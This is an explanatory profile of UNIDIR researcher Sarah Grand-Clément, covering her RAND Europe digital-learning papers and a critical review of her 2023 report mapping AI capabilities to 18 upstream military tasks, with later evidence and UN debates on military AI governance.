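# Sarah Grand-Clément: career and research on military AI and conventional arms, from RAND Europe to UNIDIR

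## Education, RAND Europe and the move to UNIDIR

Sarah Grand-Clément is a Senior Researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva, which works on arms control and international security. She studies how new technologies affect conventional arms, meaning weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones. People who work on AI governance know her mainly for a 2023 report on how armed forces use AI before anyone chooses or attacks a target. Before joining UNIDIR, she worked for several years at RAND Europe, a policy research organisation.

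As of November 2026, she works in two of UNIDIR's programmes, Conventional Weapons and Security and Technology. She also coordinates the foresight research of its Futures Lab. Foresight is the structured study of possible futures, using methods such as horizon scanning, scenarios and serious games. According to her UNIDIR staff profile, she is interested in what technology can do to prevent violent conflict and in the threats it can pose to international security.

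### The institute and its two programmes

UNIDIR's origins go back to 1978, when the UN General Assembly, at its first special session on disarmament, recognised that the UN's disarmament machinery, including research, needed strengthening (UNIDIR, 2020). Later that year, on France's initiative, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on ways to set up a research institute under UN auspices. A 1980 resolution established UNIDIR as an autonomous institution within the UN to conduct independent research.

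Given that autonomy, the recommendations to states in Grand-Clément's UNIDIR reports are a researcher's proposals, not UN policy. The reports appear under the name of a UN body, but UNIDIR's publications carry a standard notice that the views in them belong to their authors and not necessarily to the UN, the institute or its sponsors.

Most of UNIDIR's money comes from voluntary contributions by governments, with a modest amount from the UN's regular budget. *Funding and support* reports $12 million from 44 donors in 2025 and puts the institute's funding needs at $16.9 million. In 2024 UNIDIR had more donors than in any earlier year, though UNIDIR (2025) still called the funding environment volatile. The 2025 donors included all five permanent members of the Security Council, so some of the states that build the most weapons also help to pay for research on controlling them. Because rival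 states are among the donors, no single government has an obvious hold on the results, but the institute may also have a reason to prefer proposals that all of them are willing to discuss.

The Security and Technology Programme dates from 2019, according to *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*, an entry in UNIDIR's own Cyber Policy Portal. Its staff work on cybersecurity, AI, uncrewed systems such as drones, and lethal autonomous weapons systems. The last is the UN's working term for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, though states have not agreed on a definition. The Conventional Weapons Programme covers conventional weapons and ammunition. The Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD, 2022) described UNIDIR's goal in this field as preventing their uncontrolled spread and misuse. The programme was called Conventional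 Arms and Ammunition until 2026, and an earlier version of UNIDIR's *Sarah Grand-Clément* uses that name.

UNIDIR lists 34 people, including fellows and graduate staff, under its Security and Technology programme. Grand-Clément is the only one it also lists under Conventional Weapons. Her colleagues on the list include specialists in AI or cyber operations, and her post combines those subjects with the older field of controlling guns, ammunition and other conventional weapons.

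### Degrees and early posts

Grand-Clément has a Master of Science in Arab World Studies, according to UNIDIR, which does not name the university. Her page on The Org, a website that publishes organisation charts, lists the master's as from Durham University, following a bachelor's degree in International Relations from the University of Sussex. It also lists an internship at the Centre for Strategic Studies and a post as Project Assistant at Shelter Centre, a humanitarian organisation, but gives no dates for either.

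According to The Org, she worked at RAND Europe from August 2015 to April 2021 and joined UNIDIR in May 2021. The site is the only source for these months and for the names of the two universities. It lists her as a Senior Analyst from August 2015, but RAND's own list of participants for an event in March 2017 lists her as a Research Assistant. Since The Org also mentions posts as Research Assistant and Analyst, most likely the dates cover her whole time at RAND Europe and she rose through all three grades in a little under six years. UNIDIR confirms that she was a Senior Analyst at RAND Europe.

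### RAND Europe

RAND Europe, founded in 1992, is the European arm of the RAND Corporation, the American policy research organisation. It is a non-profit that does research for clients including European governments, EU institutions, charities, universities and private firms. It describes itself as something between a university and a consultancy, and says its purpose is to improve policy through rigorous and objective research. According to RAND Europe's *Defence, Security and Justice*, its defence researchers study strategy and military capability, equipment purchasing, personnel policy, technology trends and the resilience of societies.

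UNIDIR describes Grand-Clément's work at RAND Europe as research on defence and security for policymakers in the public and third sectors. The author notes in the Arabic edition of a paper about schools, Devaux, Bélanger and colleagues' *التربية والتعليم* ("Education"), give more detail. In 2017 she belonged to RAND Europe's Defence, Security and Infrastructure team. She worked on security in the Middle East, North Africa and the Mediterranean, for which her master's degree would have been directly useful, and on NATO and European security, with particular attention to the United Kingdom and France.

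Devaux and colleagues name three of her projects. One dealt with how new cyber and autonomous technologies shape the way people approach ethics in conflict. Another concerned asymmetric defence in the Baltic states, or how a small country can resist a much stronger attacker without matching its forces. The third covered the geopolitical consequences of Europe's migration crisis. Devaux and colleagues give each project only about a line, with no methods or findings. The ethics project shows that she was already working on autonomous technology in war about six years before the 2023 report on military AI.

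Both RAND publications traced to her by name are about digital education, but they are a poor guide to how she divided her time there. Junior researchers often work on studies that appear under other people's names, and defence clients do not always want the studies they commission published.

### The Windsor consultation on digital learning

Both papers came out of a programme that RAND Europe ran with the Corsham Institute, a British non-profit concerned with education and digital society. From 2016 the two organisations held yearly consultations at St George's House, a venue for discussion in Windsor Castle. The 2017 series had four, on digital learning, open science, currency and civic engagement. Grand-Clément was lead rapporteur for the first, on 6 and 7 March, which means that she had the main job of turning two days of talk into a document. Grand-Clement (2017), in *Digital learning*,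 wrote it up with three RAND Europe colleagues, Axelle Devaux, Julie Bélanger and Catriona Manville. (RAND printed her surname without the accent.)

The organisers asked how digital technology could help everyone develop the skills they need to benefit from it throughout their lives. The discussion was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not attribute it. Before the event, the team held focus groups with pupils aged 10 to 18 so that the adults would know young people's views.

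The write-up centres on a distinction between two sets of skills. Digital skills are the technical skills needed to use digital technologies, and the participants agreed that knowledge of programming, coding and analysis was in short supply. Digital navigation skills are broader and include finding information, deciding which of it matters, and judging its quality and reliability. Grand-Clément reports that the group also called these "eternal skills", because people needed them long before computers and now have to adapt them to a new setting. She concluded that navigation skills are just as important as technical ones, but that schools and employers emphasise technical skills and give navigation skills too little recognition.

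Many of the pupils in the discussion knew more about the technology than their parents or grandparents did, and taught them to send texts or use a tablet. In class, teachers asked them for help with projectors and interactive whiteboards. The pupils saw their teachers as guides and thought no less of them for asking, though some worried that more technology would make the relationship less close. The adults similarly thought a teacher's job was moving from supplying knowledge towards coaching. They thought teacher training had not kept up, and they criticised education technology companies for doing too little to explore the teaching methods behind their products.

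When they discussed employment, the participants found that they lacked data. Some wanted to deal with present shortages before forecasting future ones. Others pointed out that companies often did not know, or could not say, what skills their staff already had. Grand-Clément therefore ended by calling for research on the skills people need today and on where gaps may open. She also insisted that technology should be a tool for better learning, not an end in itself.

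The write-up describes Kiron, a non-profit that let refugees begin a degree online and then transfer up to 60 credits to one of its 47 partner universities, 28 of them in Germany. It also covers Italy's 2015 school reform, which added hours of work placement for pupils in technical and vocational schools without enough consultation to establish whether employers could provide them. The participants also discussed the Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer for teaching programming. The British government had refused its makers a loan guarantee because it saw no market, but they had sold 10 million machines by the end of 2016. The group took this as a failure of government, though one success picked out afterwards is weak evidence of how well officials judge such applications in general.

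Grand-Clément presents the document as an overview of a discussion with preliminary ideas, and warns that not everyone present would endorse all of them. The list of participants is another reason for caution. Of the 27 people listed, nine came from the two organisations that ran the event and only one was a serving head teacher, so most of the criticism of teachers' skills came from people outside the classroom. She also does not say how many pupils took part in the focus groups. The document is a competent record of what an invited group thought, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence about British schools.

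*Education*, the companion paper, is shorter, at eight pages, and rests on published research. Devaux, Bélanger and colleagues wrote it before the consultation as background for the participants. Grand-Clément was the third of four authors and the only one from the defence side. Her co-authors knew the subject far better. Devaux had spent more than 12 years working with EU institutions on education policy and other topics, Bélanger had been an education analyst at the OECD, and Manville led research on innovation, health and science.

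The distinction between digital skills and digital navigation skills is already in this paper, in nearly the same words. The RAND team had put the distinction in the participants' reading before they met at Windsor, and the discussion there developed it and gave it a second name. That is normal for a consultation, but it makes the group's agreement on the point less telling than it looks in the write-up.

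In the companion paper, Devaux and colleagues cite 2015 OECD research that found no positive correlation between how much pupils used computers at school and how well they did in mathematics, reading or even digital literacy. They add that free online university courses, which supporters promoted as a way to reach excluded people, had mostly benefited people who already had higher education. Their explanation is that technology can strengthen good teaching but cannot replace bad teaching. They give the example of an app that RAND Europe was then evaluating, which primary teachers used to send pupils feedback on mathematics exercises. They say the app could help only if the feedback was good.

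The paper's forecasts are weaker. One is the often-repeated claim that 65% of children in primary school will work in jobs that do not yet exist. Devaux and colleagues attribute it to "some" and support it with a TEDx talk and a book and web article by the same writer. None of these is a study of the labour market. Another forecast is the research firm Gartner's prediction that software, robots and smart machines would take over one job in three by 2025.

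### Geneva

According to The Org, she started at UNIDIR in May 2021, the month after she left RAND Europe. She was a Researcher there before becoming a Senior Researcher. The subjects were close to those of her old team, but the readers were different. RAND Europe's researchers mostly answer questions set by paying clients, while UNIDIR's write for diplomats and officials on all sides of arms negotiations. Her experience as a rapporteur was of some use, since much of the institute's work involves bringing together people who disagree and recording what they can accept. She went on to publish on uncrewed systems, ammunition and the monitoring of peace agreements, and UNIDIR published her report on military AI about two years after she arrived.

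## How the 2023 report matched AI to 18 military tasks

Until 2023, states at the UN discussed military AI mainly as a question about weapons, in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Grand-Clément (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, set out to describe what AI could do in the rest of a military operation. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, likewise describes a decade of talks mostly about autonomous weapons, which widened from 2023 to include targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. In late 2024 the General Assembly called for work on military AI beyond weapon systems, according to UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*.

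States have a working description of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW GGE on LAWS describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the version in the group's 2026 draft report workable and urged states to keep it. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it is descriptive and leaves future understandings open.

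Grand-Clément calls selecting and engaging a target "downstream" tasks. "Upstream" tasks are the military tasks that come before, such as planning, data analysis, logistics and training. Her first upstream task is target analysis, which she explains as identifying the most relevant targets, and it is not obvious where that ends and selecting a target begins. She also excludes the assessment of strikes and emergency medical care, yet her tables include battle damage estimates and basic triage of the injured. These are small problems, but some of the tasks are closer to the use of force than the phrase "beyond weapons" in the title suggests.

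### Literature, interviews and a workshop

Other researchers, including a RAND Corporation team in 2020, had already written about military uses of AI other than weapons. Grand-Clément thought such studies were often too broad. A researcher might write, for example, that AI helps with "analysis" without specifying what it analyses or at what point in an operation. She wanted a list of specific tasks, each matched to specific AI capabilities.

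Grand-Clément began with the literature and then consulted experts. In the first interviews, former members of the military, state representatives and technical specialists checked the tasks and the areas where AI might apply. She dates these interviews to September 2022, but her footnotes also cite interviews from July and October of that year. At a workshop in October 2022, people from technical, military and research backgrounds debated the applications and their effects. More interviews followed in August and September 2023 to refine and validate the match between AI and tasks. Five European governments and Microsoft helped fund the UNIDIR programme behind the report.

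Grand-Clément names nine workshop participants and three people who validated the tables, a small group to judge the state of AI in subjects as different as radar analysis, legal advice and vehicle maintenance. Two of the nine, Peter Svenmarck and Andrew Lohn, had co-written studies that she used as sources for the tables, so the workshop was only partly an independent check on her reading of the literature.

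The timing matters more, because the workshop took place a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants could not have known how quickly large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would spread. The 2023 interviews gave Grand-Clément a chance to take this into account. According to several footnotes in the tables, recent progress in language models had left the experts divided over whether a capability already existed.

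"Near future" in the report means up to about 2035, and a capability qualifies if experts thought it "fairly certain" or "likely" to emerge. Grand-Clément justifies the date as close enough to keep the forecasts realistic and far enough away for change to reach armed forces, which buy and approve technology slowly.

Grand-Clément deliberately did not define AI, because no agreed definition exists and she feared that choosing one would restrict a discussion that had to cover many kinds of present and future systems. This kept the experts talking about uses instead of terminology, but it also leaves readers unable to tell how much of the "current" column is due to recent AI. Some entries, such as staff scheduling and building fault trees (diagrams of how a system can fail), describe jobs that ordinary software has done for decades.

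### The 18 tasks

Grand-Clément sorted the tasks into four areas.

| Area | Upstream tasks |
|---|---|
| Command and control (C2), the decision-making side of an operation | 1. Target analysis<br>2. Choice of weapons<br>3. Weapon capabilities and effects<br>4. Protection, collateral damage and risk<br>5. Mission plan<br>6. Contingency plans<br>7. Battlefield manoeuvres<br>8. Continuous assessment of the campaign's impact |
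| Information management | 9. Cleaning and fusing intelligence data<br>10. Analysing intelligence data<br>11. Own, friendly and adversary capabilities<br>12. The environment, including terrain and civilians<br>13. Synthesis of key points<br>14. Dissemination of information<br>15. Information and communication security |
| Logistics | 16. Logistical support of deployment<br>17. Effectiveness of people and equipment |
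| Training | 18. Training and simulation |

The numbering of the tasks does not reflect any order or ranking. Grand-Clément offers the list as a framework for discussion and does not base it on any particular country's military doctrine. She leaves out the daily administration of an armed force, such as payroll.

The tasks are divided very unevenly among the areas. Command and control has eight, four of them about targets, weapons or the damage they do. Training has one, which has to cover the education of personnel and all individual and group exercises. The imbalance does no harm when the areas serve only as a reading aid, but it weakens Grand-Clément's later statistical comparison of them.

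### What the tables contain

For each task, a table lists current AI capabilities in one column and feasible near-future ones in another. For logistical support of deployment (task 16), a typical case, the current capabilities include analysing the best routes and means of transport for a mission given the traffic and the environment, scheduling staff rotations, and finding cracks in propellers from images. In the near future, the experts expected AI to better predict when equipment would need resupply, based on patterns of use and stockpile data. They also expected it to optimise supply chains, with faster routes and early warnings when stocks ran low. The near-future systems would do the same work using more data and predicting further ahead.

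Dissemination of information through the chain of command (task 14) has only four entries. AI could already filter out irrelevant information and aggregate the rest. The other two entries are writing reports automatically and sending messages to the right people. According to a footnote to each, some experts leaned towards calling it current, while others thought it was still to come.

The columns are not always consistent. The report classes the simulation of future outcomes, including collateral damage, as a current capability for assessing a weapon's effects (task 3) but, in nearly the same words, as a near-future capability for choosing the weapon (task 2). A simulation may be accurate enough for one purpose and not for the other, but the report does not give this or any other reason. More likely, the experts discussed the tasks one at a time and nobody reconciled the answers.

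The tables list what is technically feasible, not what armed forces have adopted, a distinction Grand-Clément repeats several times. She writes that adoption depends on money, infrastructure, expertise, relevance and willingness, all of which she left out of scope. She assumed that every capability had reached, or would reach, at least level 7 on the standard technology readiness scale, at which a prototype has worked in an operational environment, but she did not grade them individually. That is a demanding threshold, and the tables cite no particular prototype for most entries, so the assumption relies on the experts' judgement.

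### Coding the capabilities

To compare the areas, Grand-Clément needed a common measure. She adapted five categories from a classification of AI by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre:

- Reasoning turns data into knowledge or infers facts from it.
- Perception maps a system's surroundings through images, sound and other sensors.
- Communication covers processing and producing written or spoken information.
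- Planning means designing and carrying out a strategy to reach a goal.
- Learning means that a system can predict, decide and adapt, improving with experience, without explicit programming for each case.

Grand-Clément gave each capability one or two of these codes. Her example is analysing terrain to see whether forces can cross it. She coded this as perception, because the system has to sense the ground, and reasoning, because it has to infer whether the ground is passable. She then added up the codes in each area, turned them into percentages, and drew two diagrams, one for current capabilities and one for the near future.

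One person coded every entry twice, then compared the two rounds and adjusted them where they differed. This catches slips and changes of mind, but it doesn't show whether a second person would have read the categories the same way, and there is plenty of room for disagreement. For example, predicting an opponent's behaviour could count as learning, because that category includes prediction, as reasoning, because it infers facts from data, or as both. The report does not list the codes for individual entries, so readers cannot check them.

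One debatable coding choice can also noticeably change the percentages in the smaller areas. Training has ten entries across both columns. If five are in each column and every entry has two codes, one code makes up 10% of the total for training in that diagram. Command and control has nearly 50 entries, so on the same assumptions one code makes up only about 2%.

The coding's main result was that near-future capabilities would centre on reasoning and learning. This agreed with the tables, where most of the expected gains were in data fusion (combining data from different sources), analysis, planning and simulation. The agreement is partly a result of the method, because reasoning and learning are the two broadest categories, and an entry that begins with "simulations and extrapolations" appears under eight of the 18 tasks, so the same idea was counted repeatedly. The conclusion is still plausible,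 and a reader could reach it from the tables alone.

Grand-Clément also concluded from the tables that a wide range of capabilities was already feasible, though some might never enter service. Most near-future capabilities improved on existing ones by using more data or reasoning better, and few were really new, so she expected no revolution in these tasks in the near term. She also concluded that the quality and integrity of data would remain a problem, because AI both processes data and depends on it, and she asked whether people were paying enough attention to data compared with AI itself.

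She cautioned that generative AI, including language models, was advancing so quickly that capabilities based on it might mature sooner than the others. She added that it might play an important role once developers combined it with predictive AI.

### The forecast against evidence from 2025 and 2026

Her forecast period ends in nine years, so it is too early to say that any near-future capability failed to arrive. But the forecast has already proved too slow for language models. Most of the detailed evidence is American, but this matters less because one working example is enough to show that something is feasible.

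The clearest case is the automatic report, on which the experts of 2023 disagreed. US Transportation Command moves troops and cargo around the world for the American armed forces. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, it put data scientists next to its operations staff and told them to deliver a first version of each tool within 24 hours. Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, said in an interview that the team built about 33 apps in the first two weeks (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). One summarised diplomatic cables that affected transport, such as those on overflight restrictions. The team then extended it to aircraft and cargo movements, so that each morning the commander could get a summary of the past 24 hours, including how many movements were late, in about 15 seconds instead of the hours it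 used to take four or five people.

Samuelson was describing his own project, and his figures measure speed, not accuracy. They also don't resolve one of Grand-Clément's concerns, that the few tools for task 14 would not necessarily speed up communication along the entire chain of command. The 15-second summary speeds up only the link between a commander and his staff.

Planning has moved quickly too. Under task 5, the tables list courses of action (alternative plans from which a commander can choose) within a single domain, such as air or land, as a current capability, and plans across several domains as a near-future one. The US Air Force tested AI on such planning in its 2025 DASH experiments. In the second experiment, AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but not all of them would have worked, a general told Breaking Defense (2025). An Air Force account, Air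 University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy on a par with people's.

The third experiment, that autumn, dealt with several domains at once. According to Henley in the official Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The article also reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

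That comparison favours the AI tools, as the officer in charge explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training and put them under time pressure. Everyone had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, and the developers of the best tool had carefully converted all of it into a form their software could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. The experiment also used unclassified stand-ins for real networks and data, so the tools arguably fall short of Grand-Clément's threshold of a prototype in an operational environment. The Transportation Command tools clearly meet that threshold, because staff used them during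 a war.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) is a more demanding test of planning. It tested 20 language models on the first analytical step of American military planning, in which a staff reads everything available and defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, some of them incomplete or contradictory. They also wrote a total of 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs. Another language model graded the briefs, and it agreed with four qualified planners about as well as they agreed with one another.

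The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of models, the briefs met 58% of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49% when the model had to combine several facts, and 33% when it had to infer a judgement that no document contained. Six in ten failures were omissions, which are hard to notice in a fluent brief. The models did worst at working out what information the commander would still need before deciding.

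Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human briefs to compare, so nobody knows what a good staff would score, and a 3,000-word limit constrained some models. But the results fit the 2023 tables fairly well. The models are strongest at extracting and summarising information, which the experts in 2023 thought AI could already do or nearly do. Their reasoning, which the experts expected to get better in the near future, has improved a great deal since then but is still weaker.

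The prediction of no revolution has turned out to be the weakest part of the forecast. Most of the new tools do an old staff job faster, which is what Grand-Clément meant by an enhancement. But the distinction between an enhancement and a revolution is much less useful when hours of work by several people shrink to 15 seconds. Her reservation about generative AI was a better guide than the main finding it qualified.

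Grand-Clément did not try to measure adoption, but it has also been faster than her remarks about slow procurement suggest, at least in the United States. According to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial language models, by June 2026, and officials boasted of writing reports to Congress with it. The platform also illustrates why a feasible use of AI may not be adopted. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had planned to include Anthropic's Claude. The plan collapsed because Anthropic wanted contractual limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. Grand-Clément did not list a supplier's conditions among the factors in adoption.

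Data fusion has advanced much as the tables predicted. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, flight paths, ship tracking and classified intelligence in one interface. An AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. Its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

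Logistics is further behind. At the conference Harper covered, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department was very good at tactical uses of AI but not good at connecting its supply-chain data back through procurement to the early suppliers, which it would need to do to prepare for a war lasting months. The optimised supply chains of task 16 depend on such connected data, and Grand-Clément had warned in 2023 that fragmented systems would hold AI back.

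## The case for governing military AI beyond weapons

Grand-Clément matched AI to military tasks to make a point about policy, which she develops in the last two chapters of her 2023 report. She argues that AI used in upstream tasks, before anyone selects or attacks a target, affects later decisions about force. AI causes many of the same problems there as it does in weapons, and it is less visible, so armed forces may adopt it with less dispute. She concludes that states should consider AI in all military tasks, both in national strategies and in international talks.

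She proposes only that governments and diplomats take upstream AI into account, without calling for a ban, treaty or specific rule. She adds that uncertainty about which capabilities exist, and who will use them and how, can itself make states insecure.

### From staff work to the use of force

Work that precedes an attack affects the use of force mainly by changing how fast commanders act and what they know. If AI gives them a more detailed analysis of the battlefield and a set of plans to choose from, they can select and attack targets sooner. Errors in this earlier work can also affect the use of force. False data may only delay supplies, but it may also distort an analysis on which lives depend.

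Recent wars support the case for governing AI beyond weapons in the tasks closest to a strike. US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026, as Klare reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, raised the example of Gaza in a submission to the UN Secretary-General, published with his report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). The coalition cited press and human rights reports that Israeli systems had suggested people to strike, and that officers had quickly approved vast numbers of these suggestions with minimal scrutiny. It argued that such strikes are not far from strikes by an autonomous weapon.

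Other tasks on Grand-Clément's list have a much weaker link to an attack. A bad forecast of engine wear can ground an aircraft, but many other decisions come between that forecast and an attack. She concedes that upstream uses may matter less for escalation and loss of life, but calls every task important in its own right. She does not rank the tasks by how strongly they affect an attack, though officials with limited time would need such a ranking.

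### Benefits and shared problems

The experts she consulted named largely the same effects for all four areas of military work. Each main benefit they expected has a closely related risk.

| Claimed benefit | What AI would do | Related risk |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of large amounts of data | Make planning more accurate, reduce casualties and give early warning of conflict | Data may be scarce, fragmented or out of date |
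| Speed | Assess sensor data and pass on information faster | Events may outrun people's ability to follow them |
| Planning | Offer alternatives and detect when events depart from the plan | Staff may lose the skill of planning |
| Safety and security | Detect cyberthreats and worn equipment | Attackers may hack the AI or feed it false data |
| Efficient use of personnel | Reduce errors and allow smaller staffs in battalions and brigades | Too few people may be able to do the work if power or computing fails |

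Some of these hopes and fears nearly contradict each other. Deep learning might extrapolate beyond existing data to scenarios nobody had foreseen, but AI in a wargame might only repeat the information it already had. Grand-Clément reports both possibilities without judging which is more likely.

Opaque AI reasoning is a problem for every task, because people find it hard to contest a result when they cannot see how the system reached it, whether the result is a target, an estimate of civilian harm or a repair schedule. They may then distrust the system or rely on it too much. Staff who rely on it too much may collect only the data that the AI can use, or miss the cultural context that a short summary leaves out. Allies' systems may also recommend different things, or one army may accept AI in planning when another does not. Grand-Clément asks whether allies would then have to do without AI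 in joint operations.

The evidence for these problems is uneven. She cites research on how automation can erode airline pilots' flying skills, and the experts thought officers could lose the ability to plan in a similar way. That is plausible, but planning a campaign is a different skill from flying an aircraft, and she admits it is hard to know how people will react. Poor data, opacity and hacking also affect AI in hospitals and banks. They occur in both logistics and weapons, but are not necessarily equally serious in both.

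She also warns that some of the expected benefits are unrealistic. Her example is faster communication along the whole chain of command, which the experts counted as a strength of AI although her tables list few tools for it. She also doubts whether AI will analyse data more accurately than people or devise better tactics, since both depend on the data and infrastructure an armed force has.

Later evidence supports the communication example better than the general warning. The summaries at US Transportation Command speed up only one step in the process, but AI did well with carefully prepared material in the US Air Force's planning experiments.

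### Who sets the tempo

The experts feared that AI would speed up military operations until people could no longer keep up. They added that this depends on the context, since a deliberate strike differs from a fast-moving battle. Grand-Clément responds using the OODA loop, a standard military model in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act. She argues that unless armed forces remove people from the process completely, people will still determine how fast it goes, and so can control both the tempo and the use of AI.

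This is logically sound, because a process that has to wait for a person cannot run faster than that person. But people can deal with a queue by spending less time on each item. Suppose an officer reviews eight proposed targets in an eight-hour shift. If AI raises the number to 480, the officer can still spend an hour on each and let most of them wait, or can approve one a minute. A human is in the loop either way, but has very little control when approving one target a minute. The reports from Gaza describe something like this rapid approval.

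Grand-Clément's reply establishes that people can hold the tempo down, but critics mostly doubt that they will. An army that slows down to think may lose to an opponent that does not, so neither side may feel able to use this control. States that wrote to the Secretary-General listed the shrinking time for decisions among their concerns.

### Low risk and acceptable error

Grand-Clément leaves open how to decide that a task is "low risk", and whether people will accept more risk from a system just because its task is far removed from the use of weapons. Her examples of supposedly low-risk work are classifying and summarising data. Either could change how forces use weapons if the system left out something important, and in the 2026 test of language models on military planning, most failures were omissions. She also asks which tasks need meaningful human control (real human judgement and authority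 over what a system does), and how explainable a system must be before anyone uses it.

Another question is what error rate is acceptable for machines compared with people, since false data can mislead both. Comparing average error rates would not be enough to answer it, because units that use the same model may all make the same mistake at once, while analysts may each make different ones. It also matters whether someone later in the process is likely to catch the error. Grand-Clément does not suggest who should set these standards.

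### Less visible, less disputed

Grand-Clément suggests that upstream AI may meet less resistance because fewer people notice it. This is the least supported part of her argument, as she cites no evidence for it.

Later events partly fit this argument. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that 73 states replied when the Secretary-General asked for views on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2024, but only 31 replied when he asked about other military AI in 2025. They take this as a sign that states have more developed positions on autonomous weapons, or are better able to address them. Argentina, one of the 31, called AI a legitimate and valuable tool, particularly in non-lethal uses such as logistics and training, and asked for a clear distinction between lethal and non-lethal uses.

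But Pentagon officials have boasted about their upstream AI, and their dispute with Anthropic was over weapons and surveillance, not office work. People probably object less to AI in office work because they think little is at stake, not because they cannot see it. If so, publicity alone will not bring these uses under scrutiny, and the case for governing them depends even more on showing how they affect the use of force.

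### The debate widens

International interest in the wider uses of military AI began before Grand-Clément's report. In 2020 UNIDIR published a study of AI in military decision-making by Giacomo Persi Paoli and others. In February 2023 the Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Grand-Clément quotes the summit's call to action on the growing range of applications for which armed forces were using AI. She was still interviewing experts in September 2023. A second summit, in Seoul in 2024, ended with a Blueprint for Action.

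On 24 December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems.

This is very close to the change Grand-Clément had recommended a year earlier, but it is not evidence that she brought it about. Her report was one contribution to a change already under way. The resolution's sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea, also hosted the first two REAIM summits. According to SIPRI, policymakers paid attention in 2025 to AI that supports military decisions because of reports of its use in conflicts, especially in Gaza and Ukraine.

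### UNIDIR's submission and road map

UNIDIR sent the Secretary-General a submission by six researchers: Persi Paoli, Yasmin Afina, Grand-Clément, Ioana Puscas, Shimona Mohan and Jessica Abowitz. Persi Paoli, Afina and Puscas had reviewed the 2023 report before it came out. Afina and Grand-Clément had also written *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper on including data governance in responsible military AI.

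In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues sort the uses of AI into six groups. Four closely match the areas of the 2023 report, which the submission cites. The other two are advanced autonomy, as in drones, and organisational work such as finance and recruitment. Grand-Clément had left out routine administration, so the submission covers more than she had proposed. Persi Paoli and colleagues also point out that some armed forces guard borders, fight organised crime or deliver disaster relief, so "the military domain" has no single definition. They see this variety as a reason for flexible rules, though it also makes the limits of the subject harder to define.

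The submission treats speed as a serious danger. If two opponents deploy systems that react to each other in microseconds, a crisis could escalate before commanders can negotiate or intervene. Persi Paoli and colleagues call such "flash wars" plausible. Grand-Clément's reply on tempo does not cover this case, because people are no longer involved in the decisions. Persi Paoli and colleagues add that even slower systems might recommend more aggressive actions, or people might misread their advice.

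Their road map has ten steps and is much more specific than the 2023 recommendations. One step is for the UN, two are regional and seven are national. They want states to set up a UN process on military AI that could produce core principles and, later, voluntary norms based on them. States could also build confidence by giving notice of some exercises involving AI and by reporting accidents and near misses. Each government would adopt a strategy for AI in defence, set standards for data, train its personnel and manage systems from design to retirement. Military rules would hold commanders responsible for AI under their command, as they are for human subordinates.

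The road map only partly addresses who decides that a task is low risk. The researchers suggest ethics boards to assess high-risk projects, and risk assessments when armed forces buy AI, but they do not define "high risk".

Persi Paoli and colleagues also published the road map through UNIDIR in 2025. The recommended citation credits the Security and Technology Programme, but a note on authorship names the same six people. Neither version identifies who wrote which passage, so the arguments belong to the group, not to Grand-Clément alone.

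### The Secretary-General's report and the 2026 exchanges

In June 2025 the Secretary-General recommended that states take concrete steps towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The road map starts with nearly the same proposal, but several states had made it too, so the resemblance does not show that UNIDIR persuaded him. Other states thought a new UN process was inappropriate for now, and several opposed norms for responsible use because they said there was no consensus on them.

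On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it. According to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the Assembly decided to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva and asked the office for a factual summary.

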